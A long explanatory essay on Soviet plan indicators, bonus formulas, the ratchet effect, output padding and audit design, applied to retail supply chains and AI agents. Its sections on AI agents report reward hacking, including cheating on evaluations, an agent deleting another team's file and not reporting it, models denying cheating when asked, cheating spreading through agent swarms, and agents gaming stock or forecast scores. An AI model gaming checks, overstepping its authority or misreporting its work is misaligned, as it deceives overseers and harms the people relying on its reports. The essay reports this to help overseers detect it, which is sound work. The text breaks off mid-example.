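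Kushnirsky watched this cycle from inside the planning system. Officials introduced an indicator as a remedy, its faults appeared, specialists wrote memos, and a few years later another indicator replaced it. He asked why nobody discussed the faults beforehand. Before an indicator takes effect, an overseer can ask several people to look for ways to raise it that would not help customers. This takes little effort; a foreman could have found a way to do this with gross output in an afternoon.

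### Paying managers to report honestly

Managers still wanted low targets after the indicator changed. In 1971 the Soviet government tried to address this directly with a new bonus formula, which Weitzman explains in *The new Soviet incentive model*.

The planner first sets a tentative target, *t*. The manager then reports how much the factory will make, *r*, and this report becomes the official target. Finally the factory produces *y*. Leaving out a fixed sum, the bonus is

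*β*(*r* − *t*) + *α*(*y* − *r*) if output reaches the report

*β*(*r* − *t*) − *γ*(*r* − *y*) if output falls short

The formula works only if *α* < *β* < *γ*. A unit promised in advance then earns a larger reward than a unit produced beyond the promise, and the penalty for failing to deliver a promised unit exceeds the reward for promising it. Soviet guidelines required *α* and *γ* each to differ from *β* by at least 30 percent of *β*.

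In this example, *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.5, *γ* = 0.8, the tentative target is 80, and the factory produces its maximum of 100.

| Report | For the promise | For the difference | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | +3 | 8 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 110 | 15 | −8 | 7 |

An honest report earns the manager the largest bonus, because the same bonus can be rewritten as a payment for output minus a penalty for forecast error. It equals 0.5 for each unit produced above 80, minus 0.2 for each unit by which the report was too low or 0.3 for each unit by which it was too high.

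Few managers know exactly what they will produce. Suppose output could fall anywhere between 90 and 110 with equal likelihood. Raising the report by one unit gains 0.2 if the factory reaches it and loses 0.3 if it does not. The two balance when the chance of reaching the report is

(*γ* − *β*) / (*γ* − *α*) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 60 percent

so the manager reports 98. The planner can work backward from this and read the report as a figure that the factory will reach three times in five.

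The three rates should reflect what the units are worth to the economy. Weitzman would set *β* at the value of a unit that others could plan on, *α* at the value of an unexpected unit, and *γ* at the damage from a missing one. For steel or basic chemicals, *γ* should be high, because a shortage spreads from factory to factory. Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously analyzed how to set the rates.

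Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but wanted to see it in practice. Kushnirsky reports discouraging results from an earlier version. The 1965 reform paid a higher rate for planned output than for output above the plan, and enterprises responded by setting even lower targets. Managers who missed a target faced punishment as well as a smaller bonus. In Weitzman's terms, fear of punishment raised *γ*. If each missing unit feels like a loss of 3 points instead of 0.8, the manager in the example wants a 93 percent chance of success and reports about 91.5. Kushnirsky's other explanation is that managers made up for the lower rate by exceeding their plans by more. This makes less sense if only the bonus formula is considered, because managers would have earned more by promising the same output in advance.

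The scheme also determines what managers earn, which may matter to a government. Miller and Murrell (1984), in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, found that planners who want only efficiency have just one bonus formula available, and therefore one distribution of managers' incomes. If the planners make that distribution part of their goal, they can no longer find an optimal formula.

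Companies can still use the idea on a small scale. Cheng (2022), in *Combining Company's Objectives and Forecast under the Soviet Incentive System*, applies it to the pay of staff who collect customers' debts, and considers the company's own target the key to making it work. The planner's target was also the weak point in the Soviet scheme, because it did not stay fixed.

### When good results raise the next target

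The ratchet effect is the loss of incentive when good results today raise tomorrow's target. For example, a manager who produces 100 units this year may face a tentative target of 100 next year. Soviet planners built the same effect into their rules for materials. According to Kushnirsky, Gosplan set the amount of material a factory could use per unit of output by cutting last year's figure. Factories therefore kept slack in that figure to absorb the next cut.

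Weitzman left the ratchet out of the bonus model and returned to it in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980), which models an enterprise that plans over many periods while its targets respond to its results. Suppose a manager earns *b* for each unit above the target, and every year the planner closes a share *λ* of the gap between the target and actual output. With *λ* at 0.4, one extra unit this year raises next year's target by 0.4. If output then returns to normal, the target is still 0.24 too high the year after, then 0.144, and so on, and these increases add up to 1. The higher targets therefore reduce later bonuses by as much as the extra unit earned, and the manager gains only because the reward comes before the losses.

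How much that delay is worth depends on the discount rate *ρ*, the rate at which the manager values money now over money next year. The reward that remains is

*b* × *ρ* / (*ρ* + *λ*)

When *ρ* is 0.1 and *λ* is 0.4, the effective bonus is 0.2*b*, so a planner who thinks the bonus is 10 rubles a unit is offering only 2.

The Soviet scheme of 1971 was supposed to limit this by fixing targets and rates for five years. The next table varies only how often revisions happen, keeping the manager's discount rate at 10 percent a year and the planner's share at 40 percent of the gap per revision. It assumes the manager keeps up the extra output from one revision to the next.

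| Targets change | Share of the reward that remains |
|---|---|
| Every five years | 60 percent |
| Every year | 20 percent |
| Every month | 2 percent |
| Every week | 0.5 percent |

Five-year targets would have helped a great deal if managers had believed the targets would hold, but ministries had long changed them mid-plan. Grigoriadis blames the failure of the 1971 scheme on the ratchet, in which planners responded to an ambitious report by setting a higher target the next time.

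Economists disagree about how much the ratchet reduces output. Bain, Miller and colleagues dispute the conventional view that it makes managers produce below capacity (*The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*). *The Ratchet Effect*, which uses surveys of managers from 2011 to 2019, shows that earlier tests could detect a ratchet effect where none existed. The formula gives the size of the incentive, but people may respond to it less than that size suggests.

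### Suppliers facing software that learns

A retailer uses software to divide its orders among suppliers, based on their past deliveries and how much they say they can deliver. The supplier is in much the same position as the Soviet manager. If the software fines late deliveries and ignores early ones, a careful supplier will promise too little. If it gives the largest orders to whoever promises most, suppliers will promise too much. Weitzman's formula addresses both problems by penalizing errors in either direction, and he suggested that a capitalist firm might use it among its own divisions. The formula requires an independent count of what arrived, because suppliers could otherwise invent output, as Soviet managers did when they padded their reports. It also covers only one quantity, so a supplier can still deliver the promised amount by lowering quality.

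The ratchet is a more serious problem here than it was for Gosplan because the software learns faster. Once its data show that a supplier can deliver in three days instead of five, it may use three days as the baseline from then on. As the table shows, a system that absorbs 40 percent of every improvement each week leaves the supplier with almost no reason to improve. An engineer who speeds up the learning to make forecasts more accurate may therefore make suppliers less willing to reveal what they can do.

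Tirole and Laffont (1988) modeled a similar case, in which a principal sees how an agent performs in the first period, updates its beliefs about the agent's ability, and offers a new contract for the second. The agent knows its own ability from the start and may quit. An able agent that performs well reveals its ability, so it has a reason to look mediocre. This reason exists even when the principal is competent and well-meaning, as long as it learns from the evidence and is free to use what it learns.

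Suppliers can sell to other customers, a protection that Soviet factories lacked. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in laboratory experiments without competition. Competition almost eliminated them, whether conditions favored the firms or the workers. A supplier that sells to ten retailers should therefore hold back less than one that depends on a single large buyer. The comparison with the experiments is weaker if all ten retailers use software that shares the same delivery records, because a supplier that switched retailers would then still face its higher target.

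Overseers can also limit what the software may do with what it learns. They can fix a supplier's terms for a year and let the software use new data only for forecasts. Or they can set each supplier's target from the results of similar suppliers, so that a good month does not raise the supplier's own target. The second method fails if the suppliers are too different to compare, or if they agree to slow down together.

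### AI agents trained on a score

The history of success indicators applies to AI agents more directly than the history of bonuses, because an agent can game a score without wanting money. Training strengthens whatever behavior raised the score, including behavior the designers would have rejected had they thought of it. For example, an ordering agent rewarded for keeping goods in stock can score highly by filling a warehouse with heaters. If the designers subtract the purchase price but forget storage costs, it may fill the warehouse with cheap heaters instead. Soviet managers took months or years to discover such loopholes, and an agent that can try thousands of plans in a simulation will probably find them sooner.

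The sales indicator should work better for a retailer than it did for Soviet industry, because shoppers can refuse a product or return it. But inside a supply chain, it could fail as it did in Soviet industry. If one company's agent accepts every delivery from another company's agent that matches the paperwork, the seller faces as little risk of refusal as a supplier to a Soviet factory did. The overseer should count a sale only when a buyer who could have refused the goods has kept them.

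Weitzman's formula carries over well to agents that make forecasts. Engineers already train forecasting models with different penalties for guesses that are too high and too low, and such a model learns to report a figure that demand will exceed with a chosen probability. The same mathematics gives the manager's 60 percent. An agent also has no career to protect, so fear of punishment will not push *γ* above the value the designers chose. But if the same agent makes the forecast and places the orders, it can improve its forecasting score by making the forecast come true. For example, it might predict low sales and then order too little stock to sell more than that.

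The ratchet effect carries over to AI agents only under certain conditions. An agent scored on a single week gains nothing by holding back, even if its designers raise the target every week. It could learn to hold back if its training rewarded results over many weeks and the target rose with its performance during that time. The people in charge of the agent already have the usual reasons to make it hold back. For example, a warehouse manager whose budget is cut whenever the agent underspends can tell it to order a little extra.

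## Checking the data the system runs on

The bonus formulas in the last section all depend on *y*, the amount a factory produced. In the Soviet Union, the factory usually supplied that figure too. Grossman (1960) explains in *Some Characteristics of the Statistical System* that officials used the same output reports to run factories, plan the next year, allocate materials and hand out bonuses. Managers therefore helped write the statistics that determined their own pay, which Grossman called "perhaps the greatest defect in the Soviet statistical system".

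Enterprises had to send in output figures within a few days and full monthly reports within 15 days, and this haste made the figures less accurate. Statistical officials pressed hard for promptness, probably in part because they could measure it more easily than accuracy. Modern stock software receives figures within seconds, whether or not they are true.

### Padding in the secret files

For decades, outsiders knew about padding mainly from censored newspapers and from emigrants, few of whom had held senior posts. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, used two sets of secret records instead. One set consists of short summaries of 59 padding trials, which the justice ministries sent to Moscow. These were among at least 160 trials held by June 1947, after a government decree in July 1946 ordered the courts to stop treating padding leniently. The other set comes from the Communist Party's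 control commission, which investigated misconduct by party members. Its files for 1943 to 1962 contain 88 cases of padding that the investigators considered proven.

| | Trials | Party investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 59 | 88 |
| Average fraud, as a share of the plan | 25 percent | 22 percent |
| Average number of offenders | 3 | 5 |
| Most people in one case | 12 defendants | 76 officials who knew of the fraud |
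| Average loss to the state | 124,000 rubles | 1.7 million rubles |

For comparison, the average monthly wage in 1946 was about 570 rubles. The frauds in the party files lasted seven or eight months on average.

The two percentages are averages of few cases, since only 10 trial summaries and 29 investigations give the fraud as a share of the plan. Officials also chose which cases to write up and probably preferred serious ones. The percentages describe the frauds that reached Moscow's files, so they don't measure how much a typical factory padded its reports.

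### Four ways to meet a plan on paper

The safest method was to keep hidden reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan in 1952 with equipment that the planners had not authorized. The factory did produce the cloth, but its productivity figure was false because it left out some of the machines. Harrison found only five cases of this kind, perhaps because the method usually went undetected. In all five, the manager was also breaking other rules, and an insider complained.

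A manager without reserves could count next month's output toward this month's plan. On August 31, 1943, tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it didn't complete the plan until September 15. By the end of September, 44 percent of that month's plan was still unfinished. The provincial party secretary told the director to make up the difference by October 5. On October 2 the factory reported 100.3 percent fulfillment for September, but it finished on October 15. Meanwhile, the minister congratulated the director on winning third prize in a national competition between factories. Workers who knew the truth started grumbling about the prize, and Harrison thinks this is probably how the fraud came out.

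Other managers delivered substandard goods. In the last days of 1960, Chelyabinsk's city leaders accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plastering, water or heating, and some had no roofs. They had done the same in earlier years. Repairs to the housing added in 1959 cost 11 million rubles, while the city executive shared out a million-ruble bonus for that year's construction.

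In the largest frauds, seller and buyer colluded. In November 1960 Ukraine was 147,000 tons short of the potatoes it had to supply to its industrial east. The republic's government let farms meet the plan with certificates promising to ship the potatoes in spring. In the Ovruch district, officials gave the farms receipts for 2,000 tons, and the state procurement office paid 340 rubles a ton, or 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, and the farms had to buy them back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton, for 1.4 million rubles. The farms lost 720,000 rubles but met their plan, and the procurement office could show 2,000 tons bought and sold at the planned margin.

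In another version, the goods existed but passed through the supply system twice. In 1958 farms in the Krasnyi Kholm district sent people to shops in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns to buy a ton and a half of dairy products, which the farms then sold to the state as their own.

Each method needs a different check. The case numbers below come from the party files. Another 31 cases had no clear type, and a few fit more than one type.

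| Method | Cases | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reserves | 5 | Count machines, land and stock as well as output |
| Borrowing from next month | 21 | Count finished goods on the last day of the month, and look for a gap in output just after it |
| Substandard goods and other simple frauds | 15 | Inspect quality, and ask the people who use the goods |
| Joint frauds with the buyer | 23 | Follow the goods to somebody outside the deal |

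The check for borrowing would have flagged factory no. 255, which reported its September plan complete on October 2 and then reported no output to Moscow for the first half of October.

### Riazan's meat

In December 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965. Meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Riazan, a rural province near Moscow, was to lead the way. Its party secretary, Aleksei Larionov, made ambitious promises, Khrushchev endorsed them in public, and other provinces followed.

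At first, deliveries seemed to grow very quickly. Farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made and counted some meat several times as it moved between provinces. A province could fill a gap by buying its neighbors' meat, but only until the neighbors started trying to do the same.

The scandal broke in January 1961. Larionov killed himself, other regional leaders lost their posts, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting.

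The farms' bank accounts had shown the trouble months earlier. Harrison quotes figures from the historian Oleg Khlevniuk showing that in October 1960, Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350.2 million. The campaign judged farms on meat, so they had less reason to falsify their debts. An overseer can look for similar figures that don't affect anyone's bonus. If a store reports record sales, its electricity bill, packaging purchases and customer returns should usually have changed too.

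Harrison also argues that the lies did less damage than meeting the target honestly would have. Larionov could have come closer to the target by slaughtering more animals, which would have left less meat for later years. Overseers who find widespread padding should therefore check whether anyone could have met the target honestly. Punishing the managers will do little good if next year's target is just as unrealistic.

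### Why nobody in the chain objected

Comparing a seller's records with the buyer's may not expose false reports, because the buyer may have reasons to go along with them. Harrison (2016), in *Pripiski (plan fraud)*, gives the example of a steelworks that reports 100 tons and delivers 70. The buyer is 30 tons short and has good reason to complain, but Soviet buyers could not risk angering their suppliers. In a case in Ovruch, the buyer even used the false receipts to fulfill its own plan.

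Matching records are good evidence only if one side would lose by confirming a lie. If a supplier today earns a bonus for delivering on time and the warehouse manager earns one for receiving goods on time, both benefit from recording a late truck as on time. If they do, their records will match, and software that compares them won't detect the delay.

Superiors had their own reasons to tolerate false reporting. A provincial party secretary looked competent when the province's factories met their plans, so the secretary in Chelyabinsk helped factory no. 255 hide its shortfall. Superiors also had trouble telling selfish managers from loyal ones, because even a loyal manager had to break some rules to get anything done. Experienced managers were also hard to replace.

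All this made penalties rare. Harrison found that four out of five party cases ended with the offender moving to another post or receiving a milder penalty, such as a reprimand. Investigators considered prosecution in only one case in seven. The penalty had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud.

The trials of 1946 and 1947 were much harsher. Courts convicted 242 of the 249 people prosecuted in the first four months and sentenced four to death. But by June 1947, Russia's justice minister was asking permission to stop sending monthly reports because there were so few new cases. Connections may also have protected some offenders. The fifth of the population living closest to Moscow accounted for half of the party investigations but less than a tenth of the trials.

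These incentives also exist outside command economies. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 6.6 percent of companies with no performance-related pay for senior executives reported accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 percent of companies where it made up more than half of senior executives' pay. The companies may have differed in other ways, so the survey does not prove that bonuses caused the fraud.

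### Equal cheating

In 1956 the economist Alec Nove argued that Soviet managers probably padded their output reports about as much one year as the next, so the statistics would exaggerate the level of output but not its growth. If every report is 5 percent too high and real output grows by 3 percent, reported output also grows by 3 percent.

The rule fails if the amount of padding changes. In this example, true output grows by 3 percent every year.

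| Year | True output | Padding | Reported output | Reported growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 percent | 105 | |
| 2 | 103 | 10 percent | 113.3 | 7.9 percent |
| 3 | 106.1 | 5 percent | 111.4 | −1.7 percent |

A forecasting model trained on the reports would learn about a boom and a slump that never happened. Subtracting a fixed 5 percent from every report would not help.

The party files show three peaks in padding: during the war, in 1952 and in 1960. Stricter investigation does not seem to explain them, because stricter investigators would also have pursued smaller frauds, which would have lowered the average loss. Harrison found instead that each additional case in a year was associated with a rise of more than 10 percent in the average loss. The control commission also admitted in 1961 that it had given padding in agriculture too little attention, so the last peak was not the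 result of a crackdown.

This is fairly good evidence against equal cheating, although it comes from fewer than five cases a year. It matters most when comparing individual years. Harrison thinks padding is unlikely to have distorted estimates of long-run Soviet growth, partly because output counted a month early is missing from the next month's total. Officials were also supposed to correct the figures when they caught a large fraud. Published meat output for 1960 and 1961 was in fact slightly lower than for 1959, but nobody knows whether the corrections removed all the false deliveries.

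Harrison's files also show that large frauds happened, often lasted for months and seldom led to serious punishment. Half of the party cases with a known percentage involved at least 15 percent of the plan. This complicates an older view, based mostly on interviews with emigrants, that small deceptions were common and large ones rare. A former ministry official had told researchers that serious people did not falsify reports because "Everyone is checking up all the time." The files cannot show how common large frauds were, since they contain only frauds that somebody caught, and Harrison still believes that small, undetected ones were far more numerous.

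It is less clear why padding came in waves. The economist Stephen Shenfield expected it to rise when plans became more demanding, and the meat campaign fits this. Harrison adds that managers probably copied one another. Managers who saw others get away with padding would conclude that it was safe, and padding would spread until it was so common that shortages became obvious.

### How many sites to audit

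The first step is to have the data collected by people who gain nothing from the result. Gosplan chose to take figures directly from enterprises, which bypassed the ministries but still left each enterprise to report on itself. Completely separating statisticians from policy causes other problems, as Ely Devons, whom Grossman quotes, observed at Britain's wartime Ministry of Aircraft Production. Planners there either ignored the separated statisticians or hired their own fact-finders, and the dull work made it hard to recruit good people. An overseer can avoid this by letting the people who collect the data work closely with the planners, as long as their pay does not depend on the figures.

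The next step is to choose sites at random and audit them without warning. Suppose 5 percent of a company's sites pad their reports, and an audit always discovers padding where it exists. One random audit has a 95 percent chance of finding nothing, and the chance that *n* audits all find nothing is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 audits, the overseer has just over a 95 percent chance of catching at least one offender.

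| Share of sites that pad | Audits needed if each one always detects padding | Audits needed if each one detects it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 299 | 598 |
| 5 percent | 59 | 119 |
| 10 percent | 29 | 59 |
| 20 percent | 14 | 29 |

These numbers are almost the same for a company with 1,000 sites and one with 100,000. A small company needs fewer audits. If five of its 100 sites pad, 45 audits are enough. Finding no padding in 59 audits makes it unlikely that more than about 5 percent of sites are padding, though it doesn't prove that every site is honest.

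The right-hand column is probably more realistic. An auditor who counts apartment blocks but never turns on a tap will not notice that a block has no water. Doubling the quality of an audit helps as much as doubling the number of audits.

Catching one offender is also much easier than deterring all of them. A penalty deters somebody who weighs costs and benefits only if

size of penalty × chance of its being imposed > gain from padding

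where any repayment of the gain counts as part of the penalty. If a company audits 59 of its 1,000 sites, a padding manager has a 5.9 percent chance of getting caught. Suppose padding brings the manager $10,000. The penalty then has to be worth more than about $169,000, even if the company punishes everyone it catches. If it punishes only one in five, the figure rises to about $847,000, which no company could collect from a store manager. But with 295 audits and certain punishment, about $34,000 is enough.

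The Soviet government mostly relied on the threat of severe punishment. It should have made punishment more certain, an approach Harrison supports with economist Jeffrey Grogger's study of deterring crime. But experiments by Günther Schulze and Björn Frank suggest that monitoring can weaken people's own wish to be honest. This is a reason to tell managers plainly how the audits work and to avoid treating every small discrepancy as fraud.

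Audits find only what auditors think to look for, so overseers also need insiders who will speak up. Soviet whistleblowers usually complained about their immediate bosses, who could retaliate long before Moscow replied. A company's employees should be able to report to somebody outside their manager's chain of command who has the power to protect their jobs. Somebody also has to collate the complaints. The Soviet control commission received more than 10,000 petitions a year in the late 1950s, investigated about 1,000 and passed the rest back to local authorities. It later admitted that it had received warnings about false farm deliveries but had not collated them.

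The overseer should increase audits when targets rise sharply, when managers' bonuses come to depend more heavily on results, or when a nearby site is found to be inflating its figures. Some audits must stay random, or managers will learn when they are unlikely to be audited. The overseer can use the reports themselves to choose the other audits. In 16 Soviet cases where Harrison could see the false figure, it was never below 100 percent of the plan, and the median was 100.9 percent. If 60 of a company's 200 stores report between 100 and 101 percent of target while only five report between 98 and 99 percent, the overseer should audit those 60 first.

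### Cotton, satellites and sensors

In the late 1970s Soviet planners demanded six million tons of raw cotton a year from Uzbekistan. *The Crisis of Soviet Power in Central Asia* (Cucciolla, 2017) says that the republic's leaders had to reach this target by any means to keep their legitimacy. Many officials met it by reporting cotton that did not exist. *Legitimation through Self‑Victimization* (Cucciolla, 2017) reports that Moscow was paying for 270,000 to 340,000 tons of this nonexistent cotton every year. Between 1976 and 1983 the fraud cost the state almost four billion rubles, and the later investigations officially involved more than 20,000 people.

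Cucciolla's archival work suggests that a 1983 corruption case in the city of Bukhara revealed the extent of the fraud, during an anticorruption campaign under the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. In a popular account, repeated in Facts and Details' *Cotton in Uzbekistan*, spy satellites instead exposed the fraud by showing that fields were empty.

Investigators would have struggled to prove the fraud from satellite images anyway, because the missing cotton was only about 5 percent of the target. If the real harvest was 5.7 million tons and an estimate from images could be off by 10 percent either way, the estimate could fall between about 5.1 and 6.3 million tons, so a report of 6 million would look reasonable. Images are much more useful for catching larger frauds, such as a farm that claims a harvest from land it never planted.

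The investigators came from outside the republic. According to a translated Soviet press account, *Up Against the "Mafia"*, the team grew to more than a hundred people from all over the country, who sometimes bought tickets in other people's names to stay ahead of their suspects. But they too had a stake in the outcome, because convictions made them famous. In 1989 a senior Soviet prosecutor accused the two lead investigators, Telman Gdlian and Nikolai Ivanov, of using torture to extract confessions, as Cucciolla recounts. Uzbek authorities began reviewing the cases and worked to rehabilitate almost 3,500 prisoners, but these authorities had political reasons to present the whole affair as persecution, so the number of guilty people remains uncertain. Companies should avoid paying auditors by the number of offenders they find, because that would reward exaggeration.

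People can also stage what a camera or an inspector will see. Asia-Plus (2015) relayed a Radio Liberty report from Uzbekistan's Ferghana region, where farmers said officials had ordered them to glue cotton back onto the plants before a visit by the prime minister. One resident, who asked to remain anonymous, described about 400 people working along the main road the convoy was due to take.

Digital platforms have the same weakness. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones along nearly empty streets, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam. The phones reported their positions correctly, but the software treated each slow-moving phone as if it were in a car.

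Sensors still make some kinds of padding much harder. A scanner that records the time of every shipment would have caught factory no. 255 borrowing from October. It would have caught the dairy farms only if each crate had its own number, because otherwise the same butter could have passed the scanner twice and counted as two deliveries. Sensors are least useful for detecting poor quality. A drone could have spotted the missing roofs in Chelyabinsk, but somebody would have had to go inside to find the missing pipes.

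### False reports by AI agents

An AI agent can file a false report even when no person wants it to. This is a form of reward hacking, which means passing the check on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 AI models on a set of computer security problems. On average, the models appeared to solve 41.5 percent of the problems, but only 26.1 percent when cheating did not count, so more than a third of the recorded successes came from cheating.

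Cheating rates vary greatly between models. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 percent |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 percent |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 percent |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 percent |
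| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 percent |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 percent |

Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

A retailer cannot use these rates to predict how often an agent will misreport its stock. Gray Swan counts several kinds of cheating together, including tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries, and many of them involve no false quantity. The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 percent, and the retailer's task might resemble that one scenario. The tests also do not include a supplier or a warehouse manager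 who benefits from the false figure. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such cheating is a warning about more serious work. That is a good reason to test an agent carefully, but the size of the risk in a supply chain remains unknown.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. All five models in the institute's computer security tests cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Telling models not to cheat helps more, but not enough. When Kouremetis did this and added explicit warnings, the cheating rate fell from 33 percent to 8.5 percent, though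 four models cheated more often after the warnings.

AI agents also copy one another, much as Harrison believes Soviet managers did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Agents that saw a cheat the checker had accepted cheated 94 percent of the time, and 34 percent still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Agents with a shared record could spread a new fraud in one working session, whereas Soviet managers needed years to spread one from province to province. An overseer who catches a false stock report should therefore correct the figure and remove the false report from any record that other agents can read.

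Engineers can penalize cheating during training, but if they penalize only the cheats they catch, they may reward the agent for cheating in ways they miss. Agents are, however, easier to audit than Soviet managers in one respect. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which an agent exceeded its authority and deceived somebody. In none of them did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so routine checks could have caught them all. Successful erasures would, though, be less likely to appear in such a collection.

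An overseer can also set a trap with a known answer. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) built opportunities to cheat into programming tasks so that software could automatically detect when an agent used them. A retailer could remove ten heaters from a shelf that should hold 50 and ask an agent to arrange a new count, using a form that would let the agent copy the old figure instead. If the agent reports 50, the retailer knows nobody counted. The retailer should set the trap in its actual forms and stock system, since an agent that is honest in a programming test may not be honest there.

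## Checking the model against the economy it steers

Even if an overseer audits every report, a flawed model can still produce bad plans. If a factory truthfully reports 100 tons of steel, but the planners' model understates how much steel a truck needs, the truck plant will run short. Auditing the data will not reveal this error in the model. ASPR, Gosplan's automated planning system, is a useful case because insiders described both its programs and where planners got the numbers they put into such models.

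### Inside ASPR

Kushnirsky describes ASPR as more than fifty subsystems on three levels. The top level held the summary plan for the whole economy, the middle covered resources such as labor and investment, and the bottom covered individual industries. Without a common database, each subsystem solved its problems separately. The designers called what they had worked out so far the "first list" of problems, but never specified how many lists would follow or when.

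Research institutes developed the system with little involvement from the planners who were supposed to use it. The institutes spent much of their time documenting how Gosplan already did its calculations. Kushnirsky reviewed some of this documentation between 1976 and 1978 and struggled to see its purpose. Planners relied on experience and personal contacts to reconcile their figures, and nobody had found a formal way to record that knowledge. The designers also could not replace the old methods with better ones, because Gosplan would not have paid for calculations it had not approved. Optimization therefore played little part in annual plans, although the head of the ASPR unit expected it to account for 35 percent of the calculations for five-year plans and 43 percent for longer ones.

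Work on the central subsystem that Kushnirsky had urged began so late that its designers had to reformulate problems other teams had already solved, but the subsystem went further than his account suggests. Shcherbinkin and Urinson, two specialists who worked on its models, described the results in a 1986 article, which JPRS, a US government translation service, published in its *USSR Report* (1987). After a trial run in 1983, the subsystem grew to 258 planning tasks in 37 Gosplan departments, all using one list of 235 products. Gosplan used it in drafting the five-year plan for 1986 to 1990. Safronov (2019), in *The Gosplan Automated Planning System as a Necessary Step*, adds that Gosplan used ASPR's results to argue for connecting other agencies' systems to ASPR, which would be the core of OGAS.

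Shcherbinkin and Urinson had reason to praise the system, but they agree with Kushnirsky that its weakest point was working out how much of each product the economy needed. This remained difficult, and many Gosplan departments were not ready to attempt it, though programming the calculations of output caused almost no trouble. *Bureaucratic and Technological Limitations*, a 2022 archival study, also lists weak hardware and software and the difficulty of turning planning into algorithms among the causes of delay.

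### Coefficients that described the plan

In 1972 and 1973 Gosplan asked every ministry to supply coefficients, the entries in an input-output table, for a long-term plan. According to Kushnirsky, the ministries' institutes worked out the inputs a ministry was requesting and divided them by the output targets it expected or wanted.

Suppose the machinery ministry wants a target of 100 million rubles and requests 36 million rubles' worth of steel, which gives a steel coefficient of 0.36. Gosplan then raises the target to 120 million but allows no more steel, so the coefficient falls to 0.30 even though nothing has changed in any factory. Because the coefficient is calculated from the plan's own figures, it cannot show whether the plan is possible. Kushnirsky reports that the institutes would have had to recalculate whenever targets changed, and Gosplan considered this too costly.

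A coefficient for a whole ministry is an average over many products, so it would have changed somewhat even with honest figures. But an average of what factories actually used would at least have described real production. The Soviet statistical administration had compiled tables of this kind for 1959, 1966 and 1972. Kushnirsky says they were used more in the United States than in the Soviet Union.

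A small economy shows what a wrong coefficient does. Each ruble of steel uses up 0.2 rubles of steel and 0.4 rubles of machinery. Each ruble of machinery uses up 0.3 rubles of steel and 0.1 rubles of machinery. Final users want 100 million rubles' worth of steel and 50 million of machinery. If *s* is total steel and *m* total machinery, then

*s* = 0.2*s* + 0.3*m* + 100

*m* = 0.4*s* + 0.1*m* + 50

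which gives *s* = 175 and *m* = 133.3. If machinery really needs 0.36 rubles of steel instead of 0.30, machine plants use 48 million rubles' worth instead of 40, and the same output leaves 92 million for final users instead of 100. To supply the full 100, steel plants would have to make 187.5 million and machine plants 138.9 million. Closing a gap of 8 takes 12.5 more steel, because making steel uses up steel and machinery.

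Computers did remove a larger error. Planners working by hand usually adjusted only the direct suppliers of a product, not the suppliers' own suppliers, according to *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016), a blog post that draws on a 1973 book about Soviet planning. If they built the whole plan for the small economy this way, they would order 135 units of steel and 95 of machinery, and final users would get only 79.5 units of steel and 31.5 of machinery.

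Faster calculation did not help when the model's categories were too broad, as in Gosplan's balance for rolled metal. According to Said, planners balanced steel tubes by tonnage, so factories preferred to make thick ones and thin tubes were always scarce. Kushnirsky estimated that products planned in physical units covered only about 40 percent of the longer list officials used to distribute materials.

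Demand figures had the same fault as the coefficients. Gosplan's balances used "satisfied" demand, which was usually lower than what users had asked for. If truck plants asked for 50 tons of steel cord and Gosplan could spare only 40, the balance would show both demand and supply as 40 tons, hiding the shortage. The original requests were not reliable either, because managers ordered more than they needed. The true need probably lay between the two figures.

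### Forecasts trained on empty shelves

Retailers can make the same mistake, because their sales records leave out what customers wanted but could not buy. Statisticians call such data censored. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning and records 100 sales, although customers wanted 200. Software trained on that record will order too few strawberries again.

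The error can grow while the forecast appears to improve. Suppose a shop sells strawberries that do not keep overnight. Customers want 80 boxes on half the days and 120 on the other half, an average of 100. Each day the software orders the previous month's average daily sales.

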